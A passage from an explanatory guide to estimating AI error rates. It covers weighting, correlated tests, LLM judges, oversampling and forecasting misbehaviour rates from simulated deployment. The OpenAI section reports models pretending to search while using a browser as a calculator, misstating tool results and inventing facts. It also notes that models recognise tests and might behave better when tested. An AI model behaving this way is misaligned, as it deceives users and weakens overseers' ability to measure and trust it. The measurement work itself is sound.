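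Results from similar conditions can also inform the estimate. Tunctürk and colleagues used partial pooling, so each AI model's failures on chemicals with several hazard codes affected its estimated error rate on chemicals with one. GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-3B both passed all 20 runs on single-code chemicals. Under different prior assumptions, the average estimate for these chemicals was as high as 7.6% for GPT-5-mini, which had also passed every run on the other chemicals, and 13.7% for Qwen, which had failed 30 of 70 runs on them. The range of average estimates for each model leaves out the sampling uncertainty that an ordinary interval includes.

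### Error rates given as multipliers

Suppliers sometimes report how much a condition raises the error rate instead of the rate itself. Suppose the company's drivers photograph delivery notes, taking 30% of the photos at night and 20% in the rain. The supplier says that the model's error rate is three times as high at night and four times as high in the rain. To use these multipliers, the company needs to know the baseline error rate, for photos taken in dry daylight, and how often night and rain coincide.

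| | Multiplier | Share of photos if night and rain are independent | Share of photos if all the rain falls at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 1 | 56% | 70% |
| Dry night | 3 | 24% | 10% |
| Rainy day | 4 | 14% | 0% |
| Rainy night | 12 | 6% | 20% |
| Weighted average | | 2.56 | 3.4 |

If the baseline error rate is 1%, the overall rate is 2.56% in the first case and 3.4% in the second. If all the rain fell during the day, the overall rate would be 2.2%. The company can't distinguish these cases using only the separate totals for night and rain, so it should count how often each of the four combinations occurs.

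The table also assumes that the two effects multiply, so that the error rate on a rainy night is 3 × 4 = 12 times the rate on a dry day. When the combined effect differs from the product, statisticians say that the conditions *interact*. For example, wet paper might reflect the camera's flash and raise the multiplier for rainy nights to 20. The average would then be 3.04 if night and rain were independent and 5.0 if all the rain fell at night. Or the effects might add, with night adding twice the baseline error rate and rain adding three times. The multiplier for rainy nights would then be 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and the average would be 2.2 however often night and rain coincide. Multiplication must also fail when the baseline is high, since 12 times an error rate of 10% is 120%.

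Testing photos taken on rainy nights as a separate condition would answer this. With a baseline of 1%, 400 such photos would give an error rate with a standard error of at most about 2 points, enough to tell 6% from 12% or 20%.

A supplier's average error rate may already include some night and rain photos. If the company multiplies that rate by 2.56, it counts their effect twice. The supplier may also have calculated its multipliers by comparing all night photos with all day photos, and all rain photos with all dry ones. If all the rain fell at night, the night photos would have nine times the error rate of the day photos, although darkness alone only triples it. The rain comparison would give 9.6. Treating 9 and 9.6 as independent effects would give an average multiplier of about 9.2, when the true one is 3.4.

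### The chance of a run without failures

People who use the document reader may care less about the rate per page than about whether a whole batch will be correct. If pages are independent draws from the profile, the chance of processing 20 pages without a failure is

(1 − 0.0225)²⁰ = 63%

The chance of getting through 100 pages without an error is 10%. Because this chance always falls as the error rate rises, converting the two ends of an interval for the error rate gives an interval for the chance. An error rate between 1.7% and 3.4% corresponds to a chance between 71% and 50% of getting through 20 pages.

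Small error rates matter a lot over many runs. GPT-5-mini passed all 90 of its runs in the chemical-hazard tests, and Tunctürk and colleagues estimated its overall failure rate at between 0.05% and 3.6%. The chance of ten successes in a row was therefore between 69% and 99.5%. At a failure rate of 3.6%, 19 successes in a row would be less likely than not.

If an assessor puts the average error rate of a mixed group of users into the formula, the share of users who see no failure comes out too low. The casual user and the specialist described earlier had error rates of 1.45% and 5.5%. If half of all users are of each type, 75% of the casual users and 32% of the specialists see no failure over 20 demands, which is 53% of all users. The average error rate, 3.475%, would give 49%. Over 100 demands, the true share is 12%, but the average rate would give 3%.

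Both calculations imply the same total number of failures. The average rate spreads them evenly over all users, but specialists actually see most of them, which leaves more casual users with none. Replacing different rates with their average therefore always underestimates the share of users who see no failures. To avoid this, the assessor should calculate the chance of seeing no failures separately for each group and then average the results.

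Batches of pages raise the same problem. Suppose the company's files each contain 20 pages of a single type. The model processes 82% of typed files, 36% of scanned files and 1% of handwritten files without a failure, and the weighted average is 72%. The earlier figure of 63% was for files that each contained a random mixture of types. The error rate per page is 2.25% in both cases, so the company can't tell from that rate how many of its files will be correct.

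Uncertainty about a single error rate has a similar effect. After 50 handwritten pages without a failure, the Bayesian method above gives an average error rate of 1.9%. Putting that average into the formula gives a 38% chance that the next 50 pages are also correct. Averaging the chance over all the error rates that remain plausible gives 50% instead. Tunctürk and colleagues use the simpler first calculation and note that it slightly understates reliability, which makes it cautious. Both calculations assume that the model starts each task afresh, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to tasks in new chat sessions.

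### Severe failures

The 2.25% counts a misspelt street name and a payment sent to the wrong account equally. Suppose that a severe failure is one that changes an amount or an account number, and that these occur on 0.05% of typed pages, 0.5% of scans and 4% of handwritten pages. The overall rate of severe failures is

0.8 × 0.05% + 0.17 × 0.5% + 0.03 × 4% = 0.245%

Handwritten pages cause 27% of all failures but 49% of the severe ones, so the company might have a person check them even though they contribute the least to the overall error rate. If a new version of the model spelt street names better but misread amounts more often, the overall error rate could fall to 1.5% while the rate of severe failures doubled. A company that tracked only the overall rate would then adopt a model that handled its payments worse.

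An alternative is to give every failure a cost and calculate the average cost per page. If a minor failure costs €1 to correct and a severe one costs €200, the document reader's failures cost about €0.51 per page, of which severe failures account for €0.49. This helps in deciding whether the model saves money, but the result depends heavily on the €200 figure. Zhao recommends keeping the severity of failures visible, and his requirement for a billing assistant covers only serious failures.

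Rare severe failures are also hard to measure. If the severe rate on typed pages is 0.05%, there is a 78% chance that 500 tests will contain no severe failure. The upper bound on the rate would then be 0.6%, which could add 0.48 points to the overall severe rate, about twice the true overall severe rate. An assessor who needs a tight bound on severe failures may therefore need many times more tests than are needed to measure the overall error rate.

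### Related tests contain less information

The interval for the document reader assumes that each test page gives independent evidence. If the 500 typed pages came from 50 documents of ten pages each, an unusual font could cause failures on all ten pages of one document. The *design effect*, a standard correction from survey statistics, measures how much this increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

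where m is the number of pages per document and ρ is the correlation between results on pages from the same document. With ten pages per document and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so 500 pages are worth about 180 independent ones. If the same is true of scans and handwriting, the standard error rises from 0.40 to 0.66 points and the usual interval runs from 1.0% to 3.5%.

Miller calculated the effect for real benchmarks using Anthropic models' results. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 1.34 points when he allowed for questions sharing a passage and 0.44 when he didn't. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, the correction made only a 10% difference, so an assessor has to measure the correlation instead of assuming it.

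Correlation is harder to measure when the tests come from only a few sources. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that contains many variants of each school maths problem. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. In the second case, 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

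Qiu also estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole templates from the test results. With only ten templates, the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. Estimating the correlation from a pilot on other questions, and widening the intervals accordingly, raised this to between 93% and 98% in the designs with few templates. A company that tests its document reader regularly could estimate the correlation within documents from earlier tests and widen its intervals in the same way. The correction worked less well for a score that counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was right, so an assessor who scores several attempts together should check that it works for that score.

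Repeating the same test adds even less information about other inputs. Tunctürk and colleagues got their range of 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5-mini by treating the ten runs on each chemical as independent. When they counted each chemical once, the range was 0.4% to 33.5%. With this wider range, they could no longer tell whether GPT-5-mini was more reliable than a majority vote among three models.

Runs without failures are especially easy to misread. Suppose the 50 perfect handwritten pages came from five writers, and the model either reads a given person's handwriting correctly every time or fails every time. The pages then count as only five independent successes, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 5.8% to 45%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that ignoring even slight correlations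 between failures can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims, and they derive bounds that allow for such correlations.

### Mistakes by the judge

So far the company has known exactly which pages the model got wrong. In practice it might use another language model as the judge. Suppose that the judge catches 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 2% of the correct pages. On typed pages, it would report an error rate of

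1% × 90% + 99% × 2% = 2.9%

which is nearly three times the true rate. It would report 6.4% for scans instead of 5%, and 19.6% for handwriting instead of 20%. The weighted average would be 4.0% instead of 2.25%, and nearly half of the flagged pages would be false alarms.

The same judge overstates low error rates and slightly understates high ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds that false alarms are the main source of error in counting rare things, because their effect is proportional to the false-alarm rate divided by the true rate. For a reliable system, a judge that rarely raises false alarms is therefore more useful than one that catches every failure.

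An assessor can correct for these mistakes if people check a sample of the judge's decisions. The earlier formula for a faulty classifier applies again, e = (m − b) / (a − b), with m now the error rate that the judge reports, a its catch rate for real failures and b its false-alarm rate on correct outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also derive an interval that includes the uncertainty in a and b. In the notation used here, the variance of the corrected rate is

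[m(1 − m)/n + e²a(1 − a)/n₁ + (1 − e)²b(1 − b)/n₀] / (a − b)²

where n is the number of pages judged, n₁ is the number of real failures in the human-checked sample and n₀ is the number of correct pages in it.

The correction can make the estimate much less precise. Suppose the judge scores 1,500 pages drawn at random from the company's real mixture, and people check its decisions on 100 known failures and 200 correct pages. The standard error is then 1.24 points, compared with 0.38 for a perfect judge, and the interval around 2.25% extends to zero. Scoring a million pages would lower the standard error only to 1.10, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 correct pages, which are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate of 2% precisely. Checking the judge on 2,000 correct pages would lower the standard error to 0.68, even with the original 1,500 judged pages.

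The formula also divides by the difference between a and b, so the correction becomes unstable when a judge can barely tell good outputs from bad ones, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. A judge may also work well on typed pages but badly on handwriting. If 20% of handwritten pages are failures, and the judge catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the correct pages, it reports a failure rate of 16%. Correcting that figure with the catch rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 1% measured on typed pages gives only 17%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating the judge's error rates separately in each group of outputs before combining the groups by weight.

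Sometimes no correction is possible. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's food-ordering assistant, which had an automated pass/fail check. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the check reported no failures, but human reviewers found 23 defects. The check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, and did not use the scores of the language model that judged quality. Such a check catches no quality failures and raises no false alarms, so a and b are both zero and the formula divides zero by zero. An assessor who sees a reported failure rate of zero should therefore test the check on some known failures.

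### Deciding whether the system passes

An acceptance rule compares the requirement with the upper end of the interval, because the true rate may be higher than the estimate. If the company requires an error rate below 3%, it can use a one-sided 95% upper bound, which would fall below the true rate only 5% of the time. The document reader would pass under the usual approximation, which gives a bound of 2.9%, but fail under the simulation, which gives 3.2%. The company should choose a method before it sees the results, and the method should be accurate even when there are few failures. If the test pages came in groups of ten from the same documents, even the usual approximation would give a bound of about 3.3%.

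Zhao describes a hypothetical billing assistant that failed its 2.5% requirement because the upper bound on its rate of serious failures was 2.9%, although the estimate was 1.8%. An exact calculation would give roughly these figures for 12 serious failures in 670 independent test conversations. An assistant with a true rate of 1.8% would pass a test of that size only about one time in four.

With more testing, the upper bound would fall below 2.5% after about 1,450 conversations if the observed rate stayed at 1.8%. The company should add the new conversations to the old ones instead of starting again and keeping only the best result. An assistant whose true rate is 2.5% has about a 5% chance of passing any single test, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. Checking the combined results repeatedly and stopping at the first pass also makes a false pass more likely, so the company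 should decide in advance how many conversations to run or use a sequential method such as Musa's demonstration chart.

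## Testing some inputs more often than they occur and correcting for it

The company in the document-reading example split its 1,500 test pages into three equal batches, but it could have divided them differently. The weights correct for any division, so the choice doesn't bias the overall error rate. It does affect the standard error, and therefore how many pages someone has to check to reach a given precision.

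### Dividing the tests among conditions

Testing in proportion to use, as in Musa's method, would mean checking 1,200 typed pages, 255 scans and 45 handwritten pages. This would lower the standard error from 0.40 to 0.37 percentage points, but it would still use too many labels on typed pages. The model reads 99% of typed pages correctly, so checking one more reveals little, while the result for a handwritten page is much harder to predict. The standard deviation of a single result, √[e(1 − e)], measures this unpredictability and is 0.10 for typed pages, 0.22 for scans and 0.40 for handwritten pages.

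One more test in a condition that already has n tests lowers the variance of the overall error rate by about

w²e(1 − e)/n²

If this figure is larger for scans than for typed pages, the company should move tests from typed pages to scans. The best division makes the figure equal in every condition, which happens when n is proportional to the weight times the standard deviation, w√[e(1 − e)]. This product is 0.080 for typed pages, 0.037 for scans and 0.012 for handwriting.

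| Division of 1,500 tests | Typed | Scanned | Handwritten | Standard error, all failures | Standard error, severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| In proportion to weight | 1,200 | 255 | 45 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| In proportion to weight × standard deviation | 928 | 432 | 140 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Testing in proportion to use would take about 1,880 pages to reach a standard error of 0.33 points, so the best division needs a fifth fewer labels. For severe failures (wrong amounts and account numbers), testing in proportion to use is the least precise of the three divisions, because nearly half of these failures occur on the 3% of pages with handwriting. If the requirement covers only severe failures, the company should calculate the division from the rates of severe failure, which gives 750 typed pages, 503 scans and 247 handwritten pages.

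The best division depends on the error rates the test is supposed to measure. If the company wrongly guessed that the model fails on 0.1% of typed pages, it would test only 510 of them and get a standard error of 0.39, which is worse than testing in proportion to use. A small pilot can cause the same problem, because fifty typed pages would contain no failures 61% of the time, and the rule would then give typed pages no further tests. The Bayesian average described earlier, which is 1.9% after 50 passes, is safer to use in the rule. When the company has no idea of the error rates, it should test in proportion to use, which does at least as well as drawing pages at random from the log.

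### Drawing suspicious inputs more often

The company can go further if it has an indicator of likely failure for each page, such as the model's confidence in its reading. Suppose the log holds 100,000 pages and the model has low confidence on 10,000 of them. It fails on 18% of the low-confidence pages and 0.5% of the others, which makes 2,250 failures, or 2.25% of all pages. A random sample of 1,000 pages would contain about 22 failures.

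Instead, the company draws half of its 1,000 test pages from the unsure ones. It should find about 90 failures among those and 2.5 among the rest. The raw failure rate is 9.25%, so the company has to correct it by giving each result a weight equal to the page's share of use divided by its share of the tests. Unsure pages make up 10% of the log and 50% of the tests, so each counts 0.2. The others make up 90% of the log and 50% of the tests, so each counts 1.8. The corrected rate is

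(90 × 0.2 + 2.5 × 1.8) ÷ 1,000 = 2.25%

The same correction works when every input has its own probability of selection. If the log holds N inputs and each draw picks input i with probability qᵢ, then after n draws the estimate is

(1/n) × the sum of yᵢ / (N qᵢ) over the inputs drawn

where yᵢ is 1 if the system failed on input i and 0 if it succeeded. This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repeated samples equals the true error rate. On any one draw, input i comes up with probability qᵢ and contributes yᵢ/(N qᵢ), so its average contribution is yᵢ/N. Adding these up over the whole log gives the number of failures divided by N. The selection probabilities cancel out, so a misleading warning sign makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

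A good warning sign makes the estimate more precise. In this example the standard error is 0.33 points, compared with 0.47 for 1,000 random pages, and matching it would take about 1,960 random pages. Oversampling also finds four times as many failures, which developers can use to improve the model. Zhao points out that a test designed this way can both find faults and assess reliability, which otherwise require separate debug and operational testing.

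### How the weights can go wrong

If the company draws 99% of its sample from the unsure pages, each of the roughly ten other pages has a weight of 90. In 95% of such samples, none of those ten or so pages is a failure, and the estimate is about 1.8%. In the rest, there is usually one failure, which adds 9 points to the estimate. The estimates still average 2.25%, but their standard error is 2.0 points, four times that of a random sample.

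The company probably wouldn't notice. If its sample contained no failures with a large weight, the usual formula would give a standard error of 0.12 points and an interval from 1.6% to 2.0%, which excludes the true rate. The *effective sample size* gives a better warning:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is about 12, although the company labelled 1,000 pages. It was 610 when half of the pages came from the unsure ones. The calculation ignores the results, so it doesn't measure the precision of a particular estimate. The half-and-half sample was more precise than 1,000 random pages because the warning sign predicted failures well. Even so, a very small effective sample size means that a few pages could determine the result.

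A simple safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the tests at random from the whole log. If that share is 20%, no input can have a weight above 5. If the other 80% came from unsure pages, the standard error would be 0.49 points, about the same as for random sampling, and the company would still find over six times as many failures.

Weighting can't correct for inputs that had no chance of selection. If the company tested only unsure pages, its estimate would settle at 1.8% however many it checked, because the 450 failures on the other pages would never be in the sample. The same applies to pages missing from the log. The assessor must also record each selection probability during the draw, since a tester who picks interesting cases by hand usually can't work out the probabilities afterwards.

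### Three studies of neural networks

Researchers applied these ideas to neural networks because labels can be very expensive. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that wants to test a tumour-detection model on its own patients. Scans are easy to collect, but finding out whether a growth is malignant may take a biopsy.

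They first tried sorting the inputs by the model's confidence. They drew 20% of the tests from the top 80% of inputs, 40% from the next 10% and 40% from the bottom 10%, then weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. For three networks that read handwritten digits, the variance of the accuracy estimate was between 0.20 and 0.38 times that of random sampling.

They then swapped some labels in the training data, for example by calling 8s 0s and 0s 8s, and trained new networks on the result. The variance rose to between 2.9 and 3.8 times that of random sampling. These networks were often confidently wrong, so their confidence was no longer a useful guide. If the error rate is the same at every level of confidence, this division of tests gives a variance of

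0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25

times that of random sampling, which is close to what happened. An assessor is most likely to need a test when the model may not suit its new environment, and its confidence is then least trustworthy.

Li and colleagues therefore proposed choosing test inputs using the network's last hidden layer, the set of numbers from which it computes its answer. Their method starts with 30 random inputs and adds five at a time, each time trying 300 random groups of five and keeping the one that brings the distribution of these numbers in the sample closest to that in the full set of operational inputs. This is meant to represent every kind of input in its correct proportion, so that the sample doesn't happen to contain too many hard ones. In 20 experiments on handwritten digits, steering a car and recognising objects in photographs, the variance of the method's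 estimates was between 0.38 and 0.71 times that of random sampling. On average, the method needed about half as many labels for the same precision.

The estimate is an unweighted average of the results. Li and colleagues treat it as unbiased, but the usual proof doesn't apply because the way the method selects inputs makes it hard to know each input's probability of selection. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) compared the method with random sampling on five other combinations of network and dataset, and found the method more precise on only two.

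DeepEST deliberately looks for failures. It draws the first input at random. Each later draw is random with probability 0.2 and guided by warning signs with probability 0.8. The warning sign can be low confidence, distance from the training data (measured inside the network), or both combined. Drawing an input with a strong warning sign makes other such inputs more likely to be drawn next. The estimate divides each new result by the probability of selecting that input and adds the failures already found, since those inputs can't be drawn again.

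Guerriero and colleagues ran 200 tests on each network and repeated the experiment 30 times. In the table, a precision of 2 means that the mean squared error was half that of random sampling.

| Dataset and network | True accuracy | Failures found: random | Failures found: confidence | Failures found: combined | Precision: confidence | Precision: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ConvNet5 | 99.1% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
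| Digits, LeNet5 | 98.7% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| Photos in 10 classes, ConvNet12 | 80.7% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| Photos in 10 classes, VGG16 | 93.6% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Photos in 100 classes, VGG16 | 70.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Confidence alone found the most failures but was less precise than random sampling on all five networks. The combined sign found fewer failures but was much more precise on three. With only 30 repetitions, a precision between about 0.5 and 2 could be due to chance, so only the two VGG16 results for confidence alone are clearly worse than random sampling. The digit networks usually had low confidence when they were wrong, but VGG16 was often wrong with high confidence on the 100-class photos. A team that mainly wants failures to learn from might accept the loss of precision, but a team that only needs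 an error rate should compare the method with random sampling on data it has already labelled.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the input space into cells so small that all the inputs in one cell should have the same correct label. They test random points in every cell and use the operational profile only at the end, to weight each cell's error rate by the estimated probability that an input in use falls there. The test points take their labels from nearby examples, so people don't need to label them.

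Zhao and colleagues used 62,500 cells on a toy problem with points in a square. The cells' average error rate was 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how often its inputs occur raised it to 0.49%, because the network made most of its mistakes near the boundary between classes, where inputs were also most common. On handwritten digits, weighting lowered the error rate from 10.7% to 3.7%. On the 10-class photos, it lowered the rate only slightly, from 23.8% to 23.4%.

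The ordinary test error on those photos was 8.5%. The cell method gives a much higher figure, 23.4%, because it also tests many slightly altered versions of each image, which a network can misclassify even when people would see no difference. The calculation treats every alteration within a cell as equally likely, but a real camera produces some distortions far more often than others. The 23.4% is therefore an error rate for a particular mixture of altered images, which may be very different from the images users submit.

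The method also scales badly because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed the photos to 16 dimensions and tested only the 23,000 most probable cells. At 6.7 seconds each, this took about 43 hours of computing. They suggest continuing until the tested cells cover, say, 99% of use. Counting all of the remaining 1% as errors would then add a percentage point to the error rate, which is too much for a system that has to be highly reliable.

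### Using a model's judgements to save human labels

*Prediction-powered inference*, introduced in 2023, is another way to correct a judge's mistakes. It combines many cheap grades from a model judge with a small number of human ones. The assessor takes the failure rate from the judge's grades on all the outputs, then adds the average difference between the human and judge grades (human minus judge) on a random subset that both have checked.

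The judge from the previous section catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of correct pages. On 100,000 pages from the log, it flags 4.0%. People check 1,000 of those pages at random and find that the judge missed about two failures and raised about 20 false alarms. The average difference between their labels and the judge's is −1.7 points, and the corrected error rate is 2.25%. Unlike the earlier correction, this one doesn't require separate estimates of the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate.

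This judge doesn't reduce the number of human grades needed, however. The standard error is 0.47 points, the same as with the 1,000 human grades alone. The judge disagrees with people on 2.2% of pages, about as often as the document reader fails, so the estimated difference between its grades and theirs is as uncertain as an error rate estimated directly from human grades. If the judge raised false alarms on 0.2% of correct pages, the standard error would be 0.21 points. A refinement of the method multiplies the judge's grades by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.5, even the original judge would lower the standard error to 0.35 points.

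The company can get a more precise estimate by using the judge's flags to choose which pages people check. About half of the pages the judge flags are real failures, compared with 0.2% of the pages it passes. If people check 500 flagged pages and 500 unflagged ones, and the company weights the results by each group's share of the log, the standard error falls to 0.23 points. However, there is a 31% chance that the 500 unflagged pages will contain no failures, and the formula would then give the same result as if the judge never missed a failure. In that case the company should use the upper bound for conditions with no observed failures, which is 0.6% of unflagged pages, or about 0.57 points on the overall rate.

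### Predicting failure rates from production traffic

AI developers can avoid most of the weighting problem by drawing tests from their own traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The team takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the reply for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. This is operational testing, so the share of bad replies needs no weights. After release, the team grades real replies in the same way and compares the rates.

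OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) studied about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 60 pairs of predicted and observed rates, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be predicted as about 7 or 15. The table gives some of the closest and worst predictions for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000.

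| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The prediction for calculator hacking, which means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have worked better for this behaviour, harassment and fabricated facts. The simulation came closer than that assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was more useful when behaviour changed substantially, coming closer on 8 of the 11 rates that rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

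The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the model's release in March. It then improved the method and replaced them in April, before looking at the data on real replies. It later corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures. The team disclosed all of this, but the April forecasts are weaker evidence than forecasts made before release would be.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. Williams and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.4 reply again to conversations from its own deployment, so that changes in what users ask could not affect the result. They calculate that if the simulation had reproduced the service perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tools are particularly hard to reproduce, because a web search may return something different the next day. For coding agents, the team gave another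 model the original code and past tool results and had it imitate the tools' responses.

Agreement between predicted and observed rates doesn't show that either is correct, because the same grader produced both and any consistent mistakes would affect them equally. A grader that wrongly flagged one good reply in 10,000 would add 10 to every figure in the table, which is more than half the rate for violent wrongdoing. The sample also leaves out business accounts, API users, conversations with file attachments and people who opted out of sharing their data, so the predictions don't cover them.

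OpenAI also tests its models on "challenging prompts", real conversations selected because earlier models handled them badly, but doesn't correct for the oversampling. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content on 6.7% of the relevant prompts but in 0.11% of real replies. In the model's system card, OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. Weighting couldn't correct these rates, because conversations that earlier models handled well could not be selected. Williams and colleagues instead used results from three earlier models to convert scores on the prompts into rates in use. For non-violent wrongdoing, this method predicted 0.7 per 100,000 and the simulation predicted 12.0. The observed rate was 11.4. Among 13 large changes between models, the challenging prompts predicted the right direction for 7 and the simulation for 12.

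Using real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognise. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will underestimate its error rate in use, however carefully the assessor weights the inputs.

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's logs, but they can use public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the method with about 100,000 conversations from the original WildChat dataset, collected in 2023 and 2024. They found that 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of 11 of the rates in ChatGPT. This is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to check whether a model meets a precise requirement. Prediction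 errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours involving tools and longer tasks, which are rare in the older conversations.

Random samples of traffic are also a poor way to measure very rare failures. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more often and correct for it. If a warning sign flagged 1% of conversations, and those included every such failure, a million draws from the flagged conversations would find about ten. Testers would still need to sample the other 99%, because if the warning sign missed half of the failures, an estimate based only on the flagged conversations would be half the true rate.

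## Bounding the result when the frequencies are uncertain

The intervals calculated so far allow for the limited number of tests behind each error rate, but they treat the weights as exact. The document-reading company counted pages to get its weights of 80% typed, 17% scanned and 3% handwritten. If it counted only 100 pages, or counted during an unusual month, the real mixture could be quite different, and the true overall error rate could be quite different from 2.25%.

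### When wrong weights matter

Suppose an assessor gives condition i too much weight by an amount δ, and condition j too little by the same amount. Correcting the mistake changes the overall error rate by

δ(eⱼ − eᵢ)

Moving one page in a hundred from typed to scanned adds 0.04 percentage points to the document reader's error rate, while moving it from typed to handwritten adds 0.19. If the model failed equally often on every kind of page, the weights would make no difference. The estimated overall rate can be off by at most the share of demands assigned to the wrong condition multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest error rates. That gap is 19 points here, so if the company assigned 5% of its pages to the wrong type, its estimate would be off by at most 0.95 points.

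Musa (1994), in *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*, studied how errors in the operational profile affect the failure intensity that customers experience. According to Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, the error in the estimated failure intensity was less than one-fifth of the error in the occurrence probability in 99.4% of the configurations Musa studied. A 25% error in an operation's frequency would therefore nearly always cause an error of less than 5% in the estimated failure intensity.

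The document reader is more sensitive than that. Doubling the weight of handwriting from 3% to 6% raises the overall error rate by 25%, to 2.82%, so the factor is only 4. Musa's higher factor is more likely when a product has many operations that each cause a small share of the failures. If an operation causes 5% of the failures, doubling its frequency raises the total by at most about 5%. AI assessors often work with a few broad conditions and very uneven error rates, so they shouldn't assume that Musa's factor applies.

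Other studies disagree about how much errors in the profile matter. In *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy* (1996), Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella tested a program with known faults and concluded that errors in the profile did not heavily affect the models' predictions. In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Mathur and Rego used randomly generated graphs to represent programs and found that the error in the estimate grew linearly with the error in the profile. Pietrantuono and colleagues attribute the difference to the different models and cases. The formula above suggests that the findings are compatible, because the error always grows linearly with δ but grows slowly when a program fails about equally often under every condition.

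### Giving each weight a range

The simplest treatment is to replace an uncertain weight with a range and recalculate the result at both ends. Suppose the company's staff think that handwriting could be anywhere from 1% to 10% of pages, with typed pages making up the difference. The overall error rate is then between

0.82 × 1% + 0.17 × 5% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.87%

and

0.73 × 1% + 0.17 × 5% + 0.10 × 20% = 3.58%

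Sampling error in the three error rates adds to this uncertainty. The usual 95% interval has a lower limit of 1.1% for the first mixture and an upper limit of 4.4% for the second.

Working backwards from the requirement is often easier. If the company needs an error rate below 3%, the estimate meets that requirement when handwriting makes up less than 6.9% of pages, but the one-sided upper bound (by the usual approximation) stays below 3% only when handwriting makes up less than about 3.5%. The staff may not know the exact share of handwriting, but they can probably say whether it could exceed 3.5%. If it could, the company shouldn't rely on the passing estimate.

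When several weights have ranges, they must still add up to 100%. Suppose typed pages could be 70–90% of the total, scans 8–25% and handwriting 1–10%. To find the maximum error rate, the assessor sets every weight to its minimum, which accounts for 79% of pages, and assigns the remaining 21% to the conditions with the highest error rates first. Handwriting rises to its limit of 10%, scans take the other 12 points and reach 20%, and typed pages stay at 70%. The error rate is then 3.7%. Setting every weight to its maximum would give 4.15%, but the weights would add up to 125%. Assigning the remaining 21% to the conditions with the lowest error rates first gives the minimum error rate, 1.55%.

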